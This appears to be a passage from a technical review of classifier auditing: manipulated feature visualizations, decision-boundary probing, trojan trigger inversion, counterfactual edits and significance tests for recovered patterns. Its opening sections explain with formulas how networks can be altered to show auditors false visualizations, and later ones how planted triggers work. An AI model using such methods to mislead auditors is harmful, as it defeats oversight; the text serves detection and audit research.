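An auditor who relies on feature visualizations assumes that they reflect how the classifier handles ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks for which this is false. They took Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and added a detector that distinguishes photographs from the noise and patterns that appear during a visualization. The detector's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 otherwise. If F is the original feather score and D the donut score, the new feather score behaves like

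A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large number. With k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 3 gives A = 0 + 8, the normal feather score. During a visualization E is 0, so the feather part vanishes and gradient ascent draws a donut. The researchers did this for the whole last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

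An inspector might notice the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed that clue by retraining the existing weights. They choose a target image x_t and train the network so that, along the route from the usual starting noise to the target, the score follows

−(γ/2)‖x_t − x‖² + C.

The gradient is γ(x_t − x), which points from the input x toward the target x_t, so each step of size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηγ. If ηγ = 0.1, less than 1% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second training objective keeps the network's responses to real images close to its original responses.

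On small networks, the visualization became a near-perfect copy of the target. On a ResNet-50, it reproduced the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian and the green of a tennis ball, but not the composition. The attack also worked on vision transformers. The attacker must know where the search will start, so an auditor could make the attack harder by choosing unusual starting images. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a defence and report that it recovers the feature's real meaning.

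Even an accurate visualization leaves much of a classifier's behavior undetermined. A snowmobile classifier that almost ignores snow, with o = 0.1s + 5.9v − 3, gives its highest and lowest scores to the same two pictures as the original, and those scores are the same. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing only a function's highest and lowest points and its values there guarantees no better prediction elsewhere than guessing the midpoint of the two values. That guess can be wrong by up to half the range.

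The path a search takes to the highest-scoring input contains more information than the input itself, since a search on the original snowmobile classifier adds snow twice as fast as vehicle, while a search on the other adds hardly any snow. In *Exposing Algorithmic Bias through Inverse Design*, Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues (2022) use many such paths to examine a network that predicts income from census data. They started from 1,000 random people, followed the gradient toward a favourable prediction for 200 steps, and compared the features before and after. The distributions of sex, marital status and family relationship shifted, while race stayed evenly spread.

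On real test data, however, the network gave some racial groups favourable predictions more often than others. Both findings can be true, because education and working hours can act as proxies for race among real people but not among Mazijn and colleagues' random ones. The number of steps also affects what their method finds, because a long enough search can turn a slight preference into a large shift.

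### Comparing activation paths

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated network, Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations' activations were about as similar to those of photographs from other classes as to those of photographs from their own class. The similarity rose only in the last third.

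Tagade and Rumbelow reply that this is a fault of the older visualization method. They measured the rank correlation between their prototypes' activations and the average activations of 100 photographs from the same class, and averaged it over layers and 11 classes.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
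| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Three pictures made with the older method scored 0.22 to 0.33 on ResNet-18, while the matching prototypes scored 0.53 to 0.61. This is good evidence that activation maximization doesn't have to produce unnatural activations.

Scoring higher than real photographs is less impressive than it sounds, because each photograph has peculiarities, and an image that combines the common features of a class will naturally be closer to the average. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their random transformations by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest similarity. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, but they still tuned the method to the measure they use to defend it.

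They reply to the proof that test accuracy can't guarantee behaviour on unknown inputs either. That is true, but a random test set, unlike a single extreme input, can be used to estimate the error rate on new inputs from the same source. They acknowledge having no answer to the fooling circuits.

A path comparison might still catch a crude manipulation. A donut presented as the ideal feather should activate donut features, and comparing it with photographs of feathers would expose the mismatch. But a careful attacker could choose a target that is accurate but incomplete, such as an academic gown with no face. That picture would activate the right features for a gown and pass the comparison, while hiding any effect of the wearer's skin colour. Geirhos and colleagues describe the comparison as a necessary but not sufficient check, and recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, not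 to confirm them.

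## Finding the smallest change that flips a label

A prober can start from a real input and change it only until the label flips, whereas activation maximization pushes an input as far into a class as it will go. The size of the smallest change that flips the label is the input's distance to the decision boundary, and what changed can suggest which features the classifier uses.

### Measuring the distance

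A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b, and its boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. A change r moves x onto the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Since the size of w·r is never more than ‖w‖‖r‖, every such change satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ |f(x)|/‖w‖.

A change that points straight along w reaches this limit, so the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖ and the smallest change is −f(x)w/‖w‖².

For the snowmobile classifier, w = (4, 2) and ‖w‖ is about 4.47. A clear vehicle in full snow has o = 3, so its distance is 3/4.47, or about 0.67. The smallest change removes 0.6 of the snow and 0.3 of the vehicle, in the same two-to-one ratio as the weights. Doubling the weights and the offset wouldn't affect the distance, because |f(x)| and ‖w‖ would both double. But the distance depends on the units, so recording snow as a percentage would change it.

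With several classes, the prober calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and takes the shortest. The nearest boundary isn't always with the class that has the second-highest logit. In the earlier example, the logits were 2.2 for chicken, 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Suppose the classifier is linear, and chicken's template differs from cat's by a vector of length 2 and from dog's by a vector of length 5. The boundary with cat is then 1.2/2 = 0.6 away, and the boundary with dog is 1.9/5 = 0.38 away.

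Deep networks have no such formula, and *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) describes the exact distance to their decision boundaries as intractable. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the distance by repeating the linear calculation. It uses the gradient at the current input in place of w and takes the smallest step that would reach the boundary if the classifier were linear. It repeats this from the new point until the label changes. In practice the steps often end exactly on the boundary, so it lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it.

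A curved version of the snowmobile classifier, o = 4s² + 2v − 3, shows how well this works. Starting from s = 1 and v = 1, where o = 3, the first step brings o down to 0.50, the second to 0.03 and the third almost to zero. The total change has a length of 0.459, close to the smallest possible length of 0.454. But it removes 3.6 times as much snow as vehicle, while the true smallest change removes only 2.3 times as much. A change of nearly the right length can therefore have the wrong proportions of snow and vehicle, which matters to anyone using it to identify a bias. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the smallest change.

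The table gives the average change as a fraction of the image's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The last column comes from a quicker method that takes a single step of the same size for every image.

| Network and images | Test error | DeepFool | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 |
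| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

By the single-step estimate, CaffeNet's boundary is closer than GoogLeNet's, and DeepFool reverses the order. A crude measurement can therefore rank two classifiers wrongly.

These distances are tiny for photographs, yet ordinary noise rarely changes a photograph's label. Much of the difference comes from the number of pixels. If the boundary is flat, a step in a random direction moves the image toward or away from it by only about 1/√d of the step's length, where d is the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values, a random change must be roughly 388 times as long as the smallest change that flips the label. For GoogLeNet, that would be about three quarters of the length of the image vector.

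### Bisection with hard labels

DeepFool needs gradients. A prober with only hard-label access can instead take two inputs with different labels, query the point halfway between them, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate a boundary crossing to within 1/1,024 of the original distance, and twenty to within about a millionth.

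For example, suppose a prober starts with two pictures with v = 0.3, one without snow and one with full snow. The snowmobile classifier outputs "no" at s = 0.5, "yes" at 0.75, "yes" at 0.625 and "no" at 0.5625. After ten queries, the interval containing the true crossing point, s = 0.6, is less than 0.001 wide.

The midpoint of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure, so Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, start with two similar images. They train one network to alter a real image slightly so that the classifier's label changes, and another to alter the result so that the label changes back. Bisection between the two altered images then finds the boundary. Each step uses only labels, but the method also needs scores because it stops when the confidences for the two classes differ by less than a threshold such as 0.0001.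 The search fails if a midpoint receives a third label.

Bisection finds a crossing point on one chosen line, so the distance to that point is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The line may also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds just one of the crossings. Karimi and colleagues measure how convoluted a boundary is by counting the label changes along lines between boundary points.

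### Directions in which the boundary lies close

Distances to the boundary are more informative when a prober restricts the direction of the change. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. They then measured how far 1,000 points were from the boundary, allowing changes only in certain directions.

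| Directions allowed | Median distance |
|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 |

The boundary was much closer along the direction that carried the label than along any other. The last two rows show how testing random directions can mislead. Three random directions usually overlap slightly with the separating direction, which makes the boundary look closer than it is along noise alone and hides the feature responsible.

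For images, the researchers divided possible changes by spatial frequency, from coarse to fine detail. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had boundaries that were close in coarse directions and far in fine ones, while distances for CIFAR-10 were more even. To find out whether the data or the networks caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the coarse and fine frequencies in the training images and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundaries were now close in the fine directions, although the new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one.

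In another test, they removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network still classified 89.67% of test images correctly, but its boundary had moved far from the images in the directions of fine detail. A network trained on the original images changed similarly after a few more rounds of training on the filtered ones. These results are good evidence that short distances to the boundary mark features the network learned from its data. To test for a suspected bias, such as reliance on a hospital tag, a prober could compare how far an image must move toward "more tag" to reach the boundary with the distances for other changes, but the prober would have to think of the tag first.

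Searching without a suspected feature poses a different problem because the boundary is close in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and, for each one, found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on up to 50 directions. They also sampled 100 random mixtures of these directions and used bisection to find the boundary along each.

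The distance grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in the mixtures too. This counts against the idea that easily misclassified images sit in small isolated pockets. They call the space of close directions large, but 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. They also excluded boundary points with impossible pixel values, which left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for ordinary networks. The boundary was probably farther away in the excluded directions, so the averages may understate its overall distance.

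The way a network was trained mattered more than its architecture or accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to cause mistakes, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. For eight of the ten classes, it also made the mix of classes across the nearest boundaries more even, so the class across a nearby boundary does not necessarily resemble the image.

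These results limit what a prober can learn from a single smallest change. If an image has dozens of perpendicular changes of nearly the same length, the shortest one is no more likely than the others to be the feature the classifier uses. In ordinary networks, the changes along the first 50 directions were also too faint to notice. To find a recognizable feature, a prober has to add a requirement, such as that the same change work on many images or that the result look real.

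### One change for many inputs

A trojan is a planted fault that makes a model give a chosen answer when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. The trigger works on nearly every input, so a prober can look for it by searching for one change that moves many inputs into the same class. This search, called trigger inversion, requires a set of clean images and usually gradients.

The search adjusts a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered version of an image x is

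x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel remains, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a target class t, the search minimizes

average over x of L(f(x'), t) + λ Σ m.

The loss L is small when the classifier confidently assigns the altered image to class t. The second term adds up the mask's values, so it penalizes patterns that cover much of the image. The prober adjusts λ to get the smallest mask that still moves almost all the images to class t, and repeats the search for every class.

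In a clean classifier, a shared change usually has to be large because it must overcome the evidence in even the most difficult image. For the original snowmobile classifier, the most difficult picture has neither snow nor vehicle and an o of −3. If the prober may add the same amounts of snow and vehicle to every picture, the change must be longer than 0.67. Now suppose that someone plants a sensitivity to a small mark with strength k, so that

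o = 4s + 2v + 40k − 3.

Clean pictures have k = 0, so the classifier labels them exactly as before. But it now labels every picture "snowmobile" when the mark is added at a strength just above 0.075. The planted weight has made the shared change about nine times smaller.

The prober compares the masks for all the classes to decide which are unusually small. Suppose that the ten masks for a digit classifier cover the equivalent of 84, 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 105, 110 and 12 pixels. The median is 96, and the median distance from it is 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 9.6. The last mask is 84 pixels below the median, or about 8.7 of these units. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version of the method from 2019, treats a class as suspicious when this figure exceeds 2. Even if mask sizes in clean classifiers followed a bell curve, this limit would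 wrongly flag a class in at least a fifth of those with ten classes.

A small mask doesn't prove that someone planted a fault. If a classifier accidentally learned to rely on a hospital's tag, one small change would also flip many images to the associated class. The same might be true of a classifier that recognizes a class by a small but legitimate feature. An auditor looking for biases would still want to know about the tag. The test can also miss a trojan whose trigger covers the whole image, such as a slight tint, or one that works on only one class of input. The recovered pattern may differ from the planted trigger, because the search accepts any small pattern that works. Researchers can measure how closely the two match only when they know the trigger, as in tests with planted faults.

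### Edits that look like real inputs

A counterfactual is an edited version of a real input that gets a different label and stays as close to the original as possible. For images, most methods use a generator to keep the result realistic. If g(z) is the image that the generator makes from the settings z, a typical search minimizes

L(f(g(z)), t) + λ · distance(g(z), x).

The first term moves the image toward class t, and the second keeps it close to the original image x. The generator restricts the search to changes it can produce, such as a wider smile. This excludes most of the faint noise that would otherwise be the smallest change that flips the label.

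*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to use diffusion models to find small changes that flip a label. ACE passes the classifier's gradient through the diffusion model's noise-removal process, which filters out changes that don't look natural. DiME encodes the image once and then steers the encoding toward the target class. Bender and colleagues use SCE, which builds on ACE and aims for sparse, varied edits.

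To look for a bias, a person compares each original with its edit and checks whether the edit changed the feature that should determine the label. In one experiment, researchers pasted a copyright tag onto photographs of faces and made its opacity correlate with smiling. The edits that turned "not smiling" into "smiling" changed the tag instead of the mouth. In another experiment, on a classifier for blond hair, the edits added or removed makeup before changing the hair. The training data contained few blond men, so the classifier was probably using makeup as a proxy for gender.

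A third example came from a real industrial task, classifying follicles in images of rat ovaries as "primordial" or "growing". Biologists distinguish the two by their layers of granulosa cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. In the dataset of 1,507 images, a rule based on size alone would be right 82% of the time. The edits for the original classifier changed the follicle's size but not the inner cells.

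Bender and colleagues then used the edits to correct the classifiers. A "teacher", which could be a person or a program, judged whether each edit had changed the proper feature. If it hadn't, they added the edited image to the training data with its original label. On the follicle images, accuracy averaged over four groups (each class with and without the misleading feature) rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. This supports the conclusion that the classifier had been using the misleading feature, since training against it would otherwise have helped little. But most experiments used a teacher network trained on data without the misleading correlation, which an auditor looking for an unknown bias wouldn't have.

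The outcome also depended on the editing method. The table gives the same kind of average accuracy after correction with each of four methods. A two-class classifier that relies entirely on a misleading feature is right on two groups and wrong on the other two, so it scores 50%.

| Task | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
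| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Cancer cells in tissue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE worked almost as well as SCE when the misleading feature was a small tag, but achieved nothing when it was the brightness of the whole background. This fits a weakness that Bender and colleagues mention, that some methods tend to make changes that affect few pixels. An auditor who used only ACE could have missed the background, so failing to find a bias with one method is weak evidence that none exists.

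Text requires a different search method because words can't be changed gradually. A tester can replace words or ask a language model for rewrites, then keep the version that flips the label with the fewest changes. If replacing "men's chess team" with "women's chess team" in a job application changes a classifier's answer from "interview" to "reject", the edit points to gender as the cause. Bender and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used text counterfactuals to enlarge training sets, writing them by hand or with tools such as Polyjuice.

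Words can also describe counterfactuals for images. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) studies classifiers that label photographs as private or public. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags, such as "woman" and "romantic moment". The method then subtracts the directions for up to three tags at a time from the photograph's embedding (the list of numbers that the classifier receives) and records which subtractions change the label from "private" to "public".

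At least one subtraction flipped the label for 99% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. When the researchers tried 200 random changes per photograph, at least one also flipped the label for 22% of photographs in the first dataset and 46% in the second. These figures fell to 3% and 26% when they counted only flips with a confidence above 0.7, so confident flips are better evidence, especially in the first dataset. The subtractions weren't small, since the original and edited embeddings had an average similarity of about 0.64, where 1 means identical.

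The successful tags in the first dataset mostly concerned nudity and intimate moments, while those in the second included documents, cars and personal belongings. The method can only find features that have a tag. Some photographs of people had no successful explanation because the language model had left out the word "people". Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of a person was enough for a "private" label in these cases, so the missing tag may have concealed an important bias.

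### Why retraining changes the counterfactuals

Two classifiers can agree on almost every test image and still have very different counterfactuals. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured this with images, text and combinations of the two. They trained a linear classifier on each of several encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an input into an embedding. They then searched a fixed region around each embedding for a point with a different label. On MNIST digits, the classifiers for two encoders differed by only 0.01 in accuracy but by 0.65 in the share of searches that succeeded.

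Two measurements helped predict whether a search would succeed. One was the distance to the boundary, estimated with the same formula as a single DeepFool step. The other was local data support, which Gemou and colleagues measured as the distance from the starting point to the 20th-nearest real example of the target class. Searches succeeded more often when both distances were short, and the two together predicted success better than boundary distance alone. Accuracy explained much less of the variation.

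The most direct test changed only the random starting weights of the head and kept the encoder, data and training settings fixed. The table shows selected results, each given as the difference between the highest and lowest values among the retrained heads.

| Data | Encoder | Spread in accuracy | Spread in search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Handwritten digits | ViT | 0.01 | 0.22 |
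| Film reviews | BERT | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.59 |

A third feature in the snowmobile example shows how this can happen. Let h be the brightness of the picture's border, and suppose that the border is black (h = 0) in every training picture. Training then never changes the weight on h, because that weight has no effect on any answer. One head might start with a weight of 0 and another with −6:

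o = 4s + 2v − 3 and o = 4s + 2v − 6h − 3.

Both heads give the same labels to every picture with a black border. But for a vehicle in full snow, the distance to the boundary is 0.67 for the first head and 0.40 for the second. A search limited to a distance of 0.5 therefore flips the label only for the second head, mainly by brightening the border. The resulting picture looks unlike anything in the training data, so it has weak data support. An auditor who saw only this counterfactual might report a bias about borders that the next training run would remove.

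Some of the variation may come from stopping training early, since Gemou and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes through the data and stopped based on validation accuracy. If training penalizes large weights, a linear head has a single best solution, and heads that reached it would all have the same boundary. They also retrained only the head, so retraining a whole network could have a larger or smaller effect. Their searches changed embeddings, and the altered embeddings may not correspond to any image or text that someone could produce.

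As with fooling images, an auditor can retrain the classifier and check whether the same feature reappears in the counterfactuals. A feature that appears in only one version may still matter if that version is in use.

### The dispute over generators

Suppose an edit turns a dark-haired man into a blond person with makeup and softer features. The classifier may associate blondness with women, or the generator may be unable to produce a blond man because its training data contained few of them. These explanations are hard to separate because developers often train both networks on the same photographs.

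Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue against using generators because explaining one opaque model with another makes it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier's boundary, the generator's idea of a normal image or a fault in the search. In their experiments, a generative adversarial network turned different "healthy" brain scans into "tumour" scans that were much more alike than the originals. Measured pixel by pixel, every edited scan was also farther from its original than 99% of pairs of real images are from each other. The classifier classified most of the edited scans as tumours, but they reveal little about what change would flip the label for a particular patient.

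The generator limits which changes can appear, but the results of Bender and colleagues are evidence that the classifier can still determine which of those changes the search chooses. Before correction, edits for the smiling classifier changed the copyright tag, and afterwards they changed the facial expression. The correction retrained only the classifier, so the difference must have come from it. Repeating the search with a second classifier and the same generator is therefore a useful check. Another is to make each visible change separately and measure how often the label flips.

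Kelly and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a generator. They first cover parts of images that the classifier labels as diseased to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label in each image. For a new image labelled healthy, they find the most similar diseased image. They then place a small rectangle on the new image and gradually shift the pixels inside it toward the values in the diseased image's minimal set. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

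The researchers tested the generators on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. The best version flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs while keeping the edited images fairly close to the originals. The generators succeeded more often on the skin photographs when the researchers allowed larger changes.

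The method doesn't try to produce realistic images. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need them, because a medically meaningless patch that produces a "tumour" label is the kind of fault an auditor wants to find. But a classifier may react to a patch it would never encounter in a hospital, so the patch can expose a weakness without showing how the classifier reaches its usual answers. The first stage also covers pixels with a fixed value, and Jain and colleagues showed with blacked-out squares that a classifier can respond to the covering itself. The range of edits depends on the variety of diseased images available, and a small rectangle is a poor way to find a bias that involves the whole image, such as a scanner's colour cast.

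In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) raise nearly the opposite objection, that edits guided by a classifier inherit its shortcuts and errors. They therefore leave out the classifier and keep the generator. Their system learns to split each image into a part common to both classes and a part specific to its own class. Three requirements enforce the split: the two parts together must reproduce the image, a second network must be unable to tell the class from the common part, and a third network must be unable to predict the specific part from the common part. Swapping the specific parts of a healthy scan and a tumour scan then adds a tumour to the healthy scan and removes it from the other.

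On brain scans, a separate classifier changed its answer for 95% of the images with added tumours and 91% of those with tumours removed. The best classifier-guided diffusion method reached 98% and 90%. The swap took a quarter of a second per image, while the guided methods took at least 16 seconds.

The drawback is that the edits no longer depend on the classifier being examined. Two classifiers with different biases would receive the same edited image, so the image alone can't reveal the bias of either. He and Gori also acknowledge that their split isn't guaranteed to be correct and doesn't identify causes. If a hospital's tag appears mostly on tumour scans, the class-specific part includes both the tag and the tumour, and the swap would probably move both. Such an edit can show an auditor which shortcuts are available in the data, but the auditor would have to change the tag alone to find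 out whether a classifier relies on it.

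## Checking a recovered pattern against chance

Every method described so far can return a result when there is nothing to find. Averaging noise produces a map even if the labels come from coin tosses, and a search for a high-scoring image always returns an image. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) warn in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* that researchers can easily mistake a chance pattern for a meaningful one, and that people asked to rate the map can make the same mistake. Psychologists often add to the risk by stretching a map's contrast to match the photograph beneath it, which can make a faint chance pattern look as strong as a real one.

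Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009 by scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some places in the brain seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the standard analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

### Testing pixels and clusters

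In a map made from white noise, a prober can divide each pixel's value by its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. If the pixel has no influence on the labels, the result, z, falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. But a map for handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so even if a classifier labels noise at random, an average of 39 pixels (784 × 0.05) would pass this test by chance.

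The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each pixel then has to be significant at 0.05/784, or about 0.00006, which means a z beyond ±4.0. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the image to 5% or less. But by the earlier formula for a linear classifier, a typical pixel reaches that threshold only after about 20,000 noise images, twice as many as a rough template needs.

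Many experiments use smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels brighten together. False alarms then come in patches, which look more like features than scattered dots do. The Bonferroni correction also becomes too strict, because it counts neighbouring pixels as separate tests. The guide to rcisignal, a software toolkit for checking reverse-correlation experiments, recommends a cluster test from brain imaging instead. Adapted to a classifier, it has four steps:

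1. Compute z at every pixel and keep the pixels beyond a cutoff such as ±2.
2. Join kept pixels of the same sign that share an edge into clusters, and add up the z values in each cluster to get its mass.
3. Shuffle the labels among the noise images, recompute the map, and record the largest mass in it. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For each cluster in the real map, calculate the share of shuffled maps whose largest cluster has a greater mass. This share is the cluster's p-value.

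Because step 3 records the largest cluster anywhere in the image, the test accounts for the number of places where a false alarm could occur. Significance applies to a cluster as a whole, so some pixels inside a significant cluster may have no influence.

A low cutoff in step 1 helps the test detect broad, faint patterns, while a high one helps it detect small, intense patterns. Brinkman and colleagues point out that choosing between a pixel test and a cluster test already involves an assumption about which kind of pattern is present. One variant of the cluster test adds up the evidence over many cutoffs instead of using a single one.

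A researcher who chooses a region before looking at the map needs only one test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends stating specific hypotheses that a test could prove wrong, such as "brightness in the top-left corner raises the score for this class". A researcher with no region in mind can look for a pattern in one set of noise images and test it on a fresh set, which is easy when the subject is a classifier.

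### Measuring the whole map with infoVal

Brinkman and colleagues developed infoVal, short for "informational value", to test a whole map without choosing a cutoff. On each trial of their task, a person sees two versions of a face, one with a noise pattern added and the other with the same pattern subtracted, and picks one. Random choices make the patterns cancel, while consistent choices leave a longer average. Its length is

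x = √(Σ p̄ᵢ²),

where p̄ᵢ is the average of the chosen patterns at pixel i. The researchers then simulate 10,000 people who see the same patterns and choose at random, and calculate

infoVal = (x − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median, and 1.4826 is the same scaling factor as in the test for unusually small trigger masks. A score above 1.96 counts as evidence that the choices were not random.

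To test the measure, they simulated participants who tried to pick the brighter pattern on 1,000 trials but answered some of them at random. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, then found that the code did not match the formula. It added up the absolute pixel values instead of taking the root of the summed squares, and it left out the constant 1.4826. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated participants who scored above 1.96.

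| Random answers | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 62.5% | 0.975 | 0.878 |
| 75% | 0.558 | 0.302 |
| 87.5% | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 100% (false positives) | 0.048 | 0.006 |

Most of the difference comes from the missing constant, which inflated every score by about 48%. The correct version raises fewer false alarms but misses more real signals. Its false-positive rate is also well below the 0.025 that a threshold of 1.96 would give if the scores were normally distributed. A prober can avoid the threshold by calculating the share of simulated lengths that equal or exceed the observed one.

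A linear classifier shows why detection falls so quickly as answers become more random. With 1,000 white-noise patterns of 784 pixels and random answers, the average pattern has a length of about 0.885σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.022σ. Fully consistent answers add a component of 0.80σ in the template's direction. This component is nearly perpendicular to the random part, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total length is about 1.19σ, which gives an infoVal of about 14. If half the answers are random, the added component is half as long and its square is a quarter as large, so infoVal drops to about 4. With 75% random answers, it is about 1.

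In this example, infoVal is the same whether the template covers the whole image or only a small mark, but the pixel test depends on the template's size. Each pixel has a z of about 0.9 if the template is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, far below the 4.0 required, whereas each of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 mark has a z of about 8.4. So infoVal is better at detecting diffuse patterns, while pixel tests can both detect and locate small ones.

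People's scores are often much lower than 14. The rcisignal guide reanalyses an experiment in which 200 people each completed 300 trials for one of ten traits, such as "dominant" or "friendly". The median individual score ranged from 0.37 to 0.97 across the traits, and only two to seven of the 20 people per trait scored above 1.96. The group averages scored between 2.03 and 18.50, but according to the guide, nobody has independently validated infoVal for group averages.

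A related package, rcicrdiagnostics, no longer fails a dataset when too few people exceed 1.96, because typical scores depend on the task and on what people are asked to picture. The package also simulates random answers separately for each number of trials. A random map from 300 trials is about 1.8 times as long as one from 1,000, so comparing it with random maps from 1,000 trials could make it look like a strong signal.

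### Asking people to rate the maps

Psychologists often test whether two groups picture something differently by averaging the maps within each group and asking new people to rate the two resulting faces. Cone et al. (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, showed that this can greatly increase false positives. Raters can agree that the two faces differ even when the difference comes only from who happened to be in each group.

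Suppose that two groups of 20 people come from the same population, and that their faces vary in apparent trustworthiness with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each group's average face looks as trustworthy as its members do on average, the difference between the two average faces will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/20), or about 0.32 points. Suppose also that 100 raters judge both faces, and that the difference between a rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across raters. The standard error over raters is then only 0.1 points, so a test that considers only variation among raters will report a significant difference about 55% of the time. With 400 raters, the rate rises to about 76%, because extra raters measure the same chance difference more precisely.

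Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, report an estimate by Cone et al. that about 66% of past studies may have had inflated false-positive rates. This doesn't mean 66% of the findings are false. One remedy is to have raters judge each participant's map, or maps averaged over small subgroups, and to use a statistical model that treats both participants and raters as random samples. Individual maps are noisier and usually take 300 to 1,000 trials each. Schmitz and colleagues therefore showed people 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time instead of two, which gave maps that were at least as good for the same number of trials.

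The same mistake is easy to make with networks. In the test of DEXTER's written reports, 100 workers rated reports on one biased classifier and one balanced classifier. To show that the bias caused a difference in the reports, the researchers would have needed several classifiers trained each way, rather than more workers.

### Repeating the measurement

A real pattern should reappear in new data. Researchers seldom check this for face maps, according to *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces*, which examined data from 12 experiments.

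In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, Canas-Bajo and Whitney (2022) tested six people on two days with Mooney faces, which are blotchy black-and-white pictures that are easy to recognize as faces upright but very hard upside down. On each trial, people chose the more face-like of two noisy versions. The researchers correlated the maps made from each person's answers on the two days, then repeated the calculation with 1,000 maps made from shuffled answers.

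The average correlation (on a scale that differs little from the ordinary one at these values) was 0.26 for upright faces and 0.18 for inverted ones. Only the upright result was significantly higher than those from shuffled answers. The maps included the underlying face, which makes even random maps resemble each other, so 0.18 might have looked like modest reliability if compared with zero.

Brinkman and colleagues also had 67 people repeat the task three to five days later. Differences in infoVal explained 63% of the variation in how closely each person's two maps matched. The coding error should hardly affect this result, because multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the percentage unchanged.

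When a second session isn't possible, a prober can split the data in half at random, make a map from each half, and correlate the two maps. Each half has only half the data, so this correlation, r, underestimates the reliability of the full map. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

full reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

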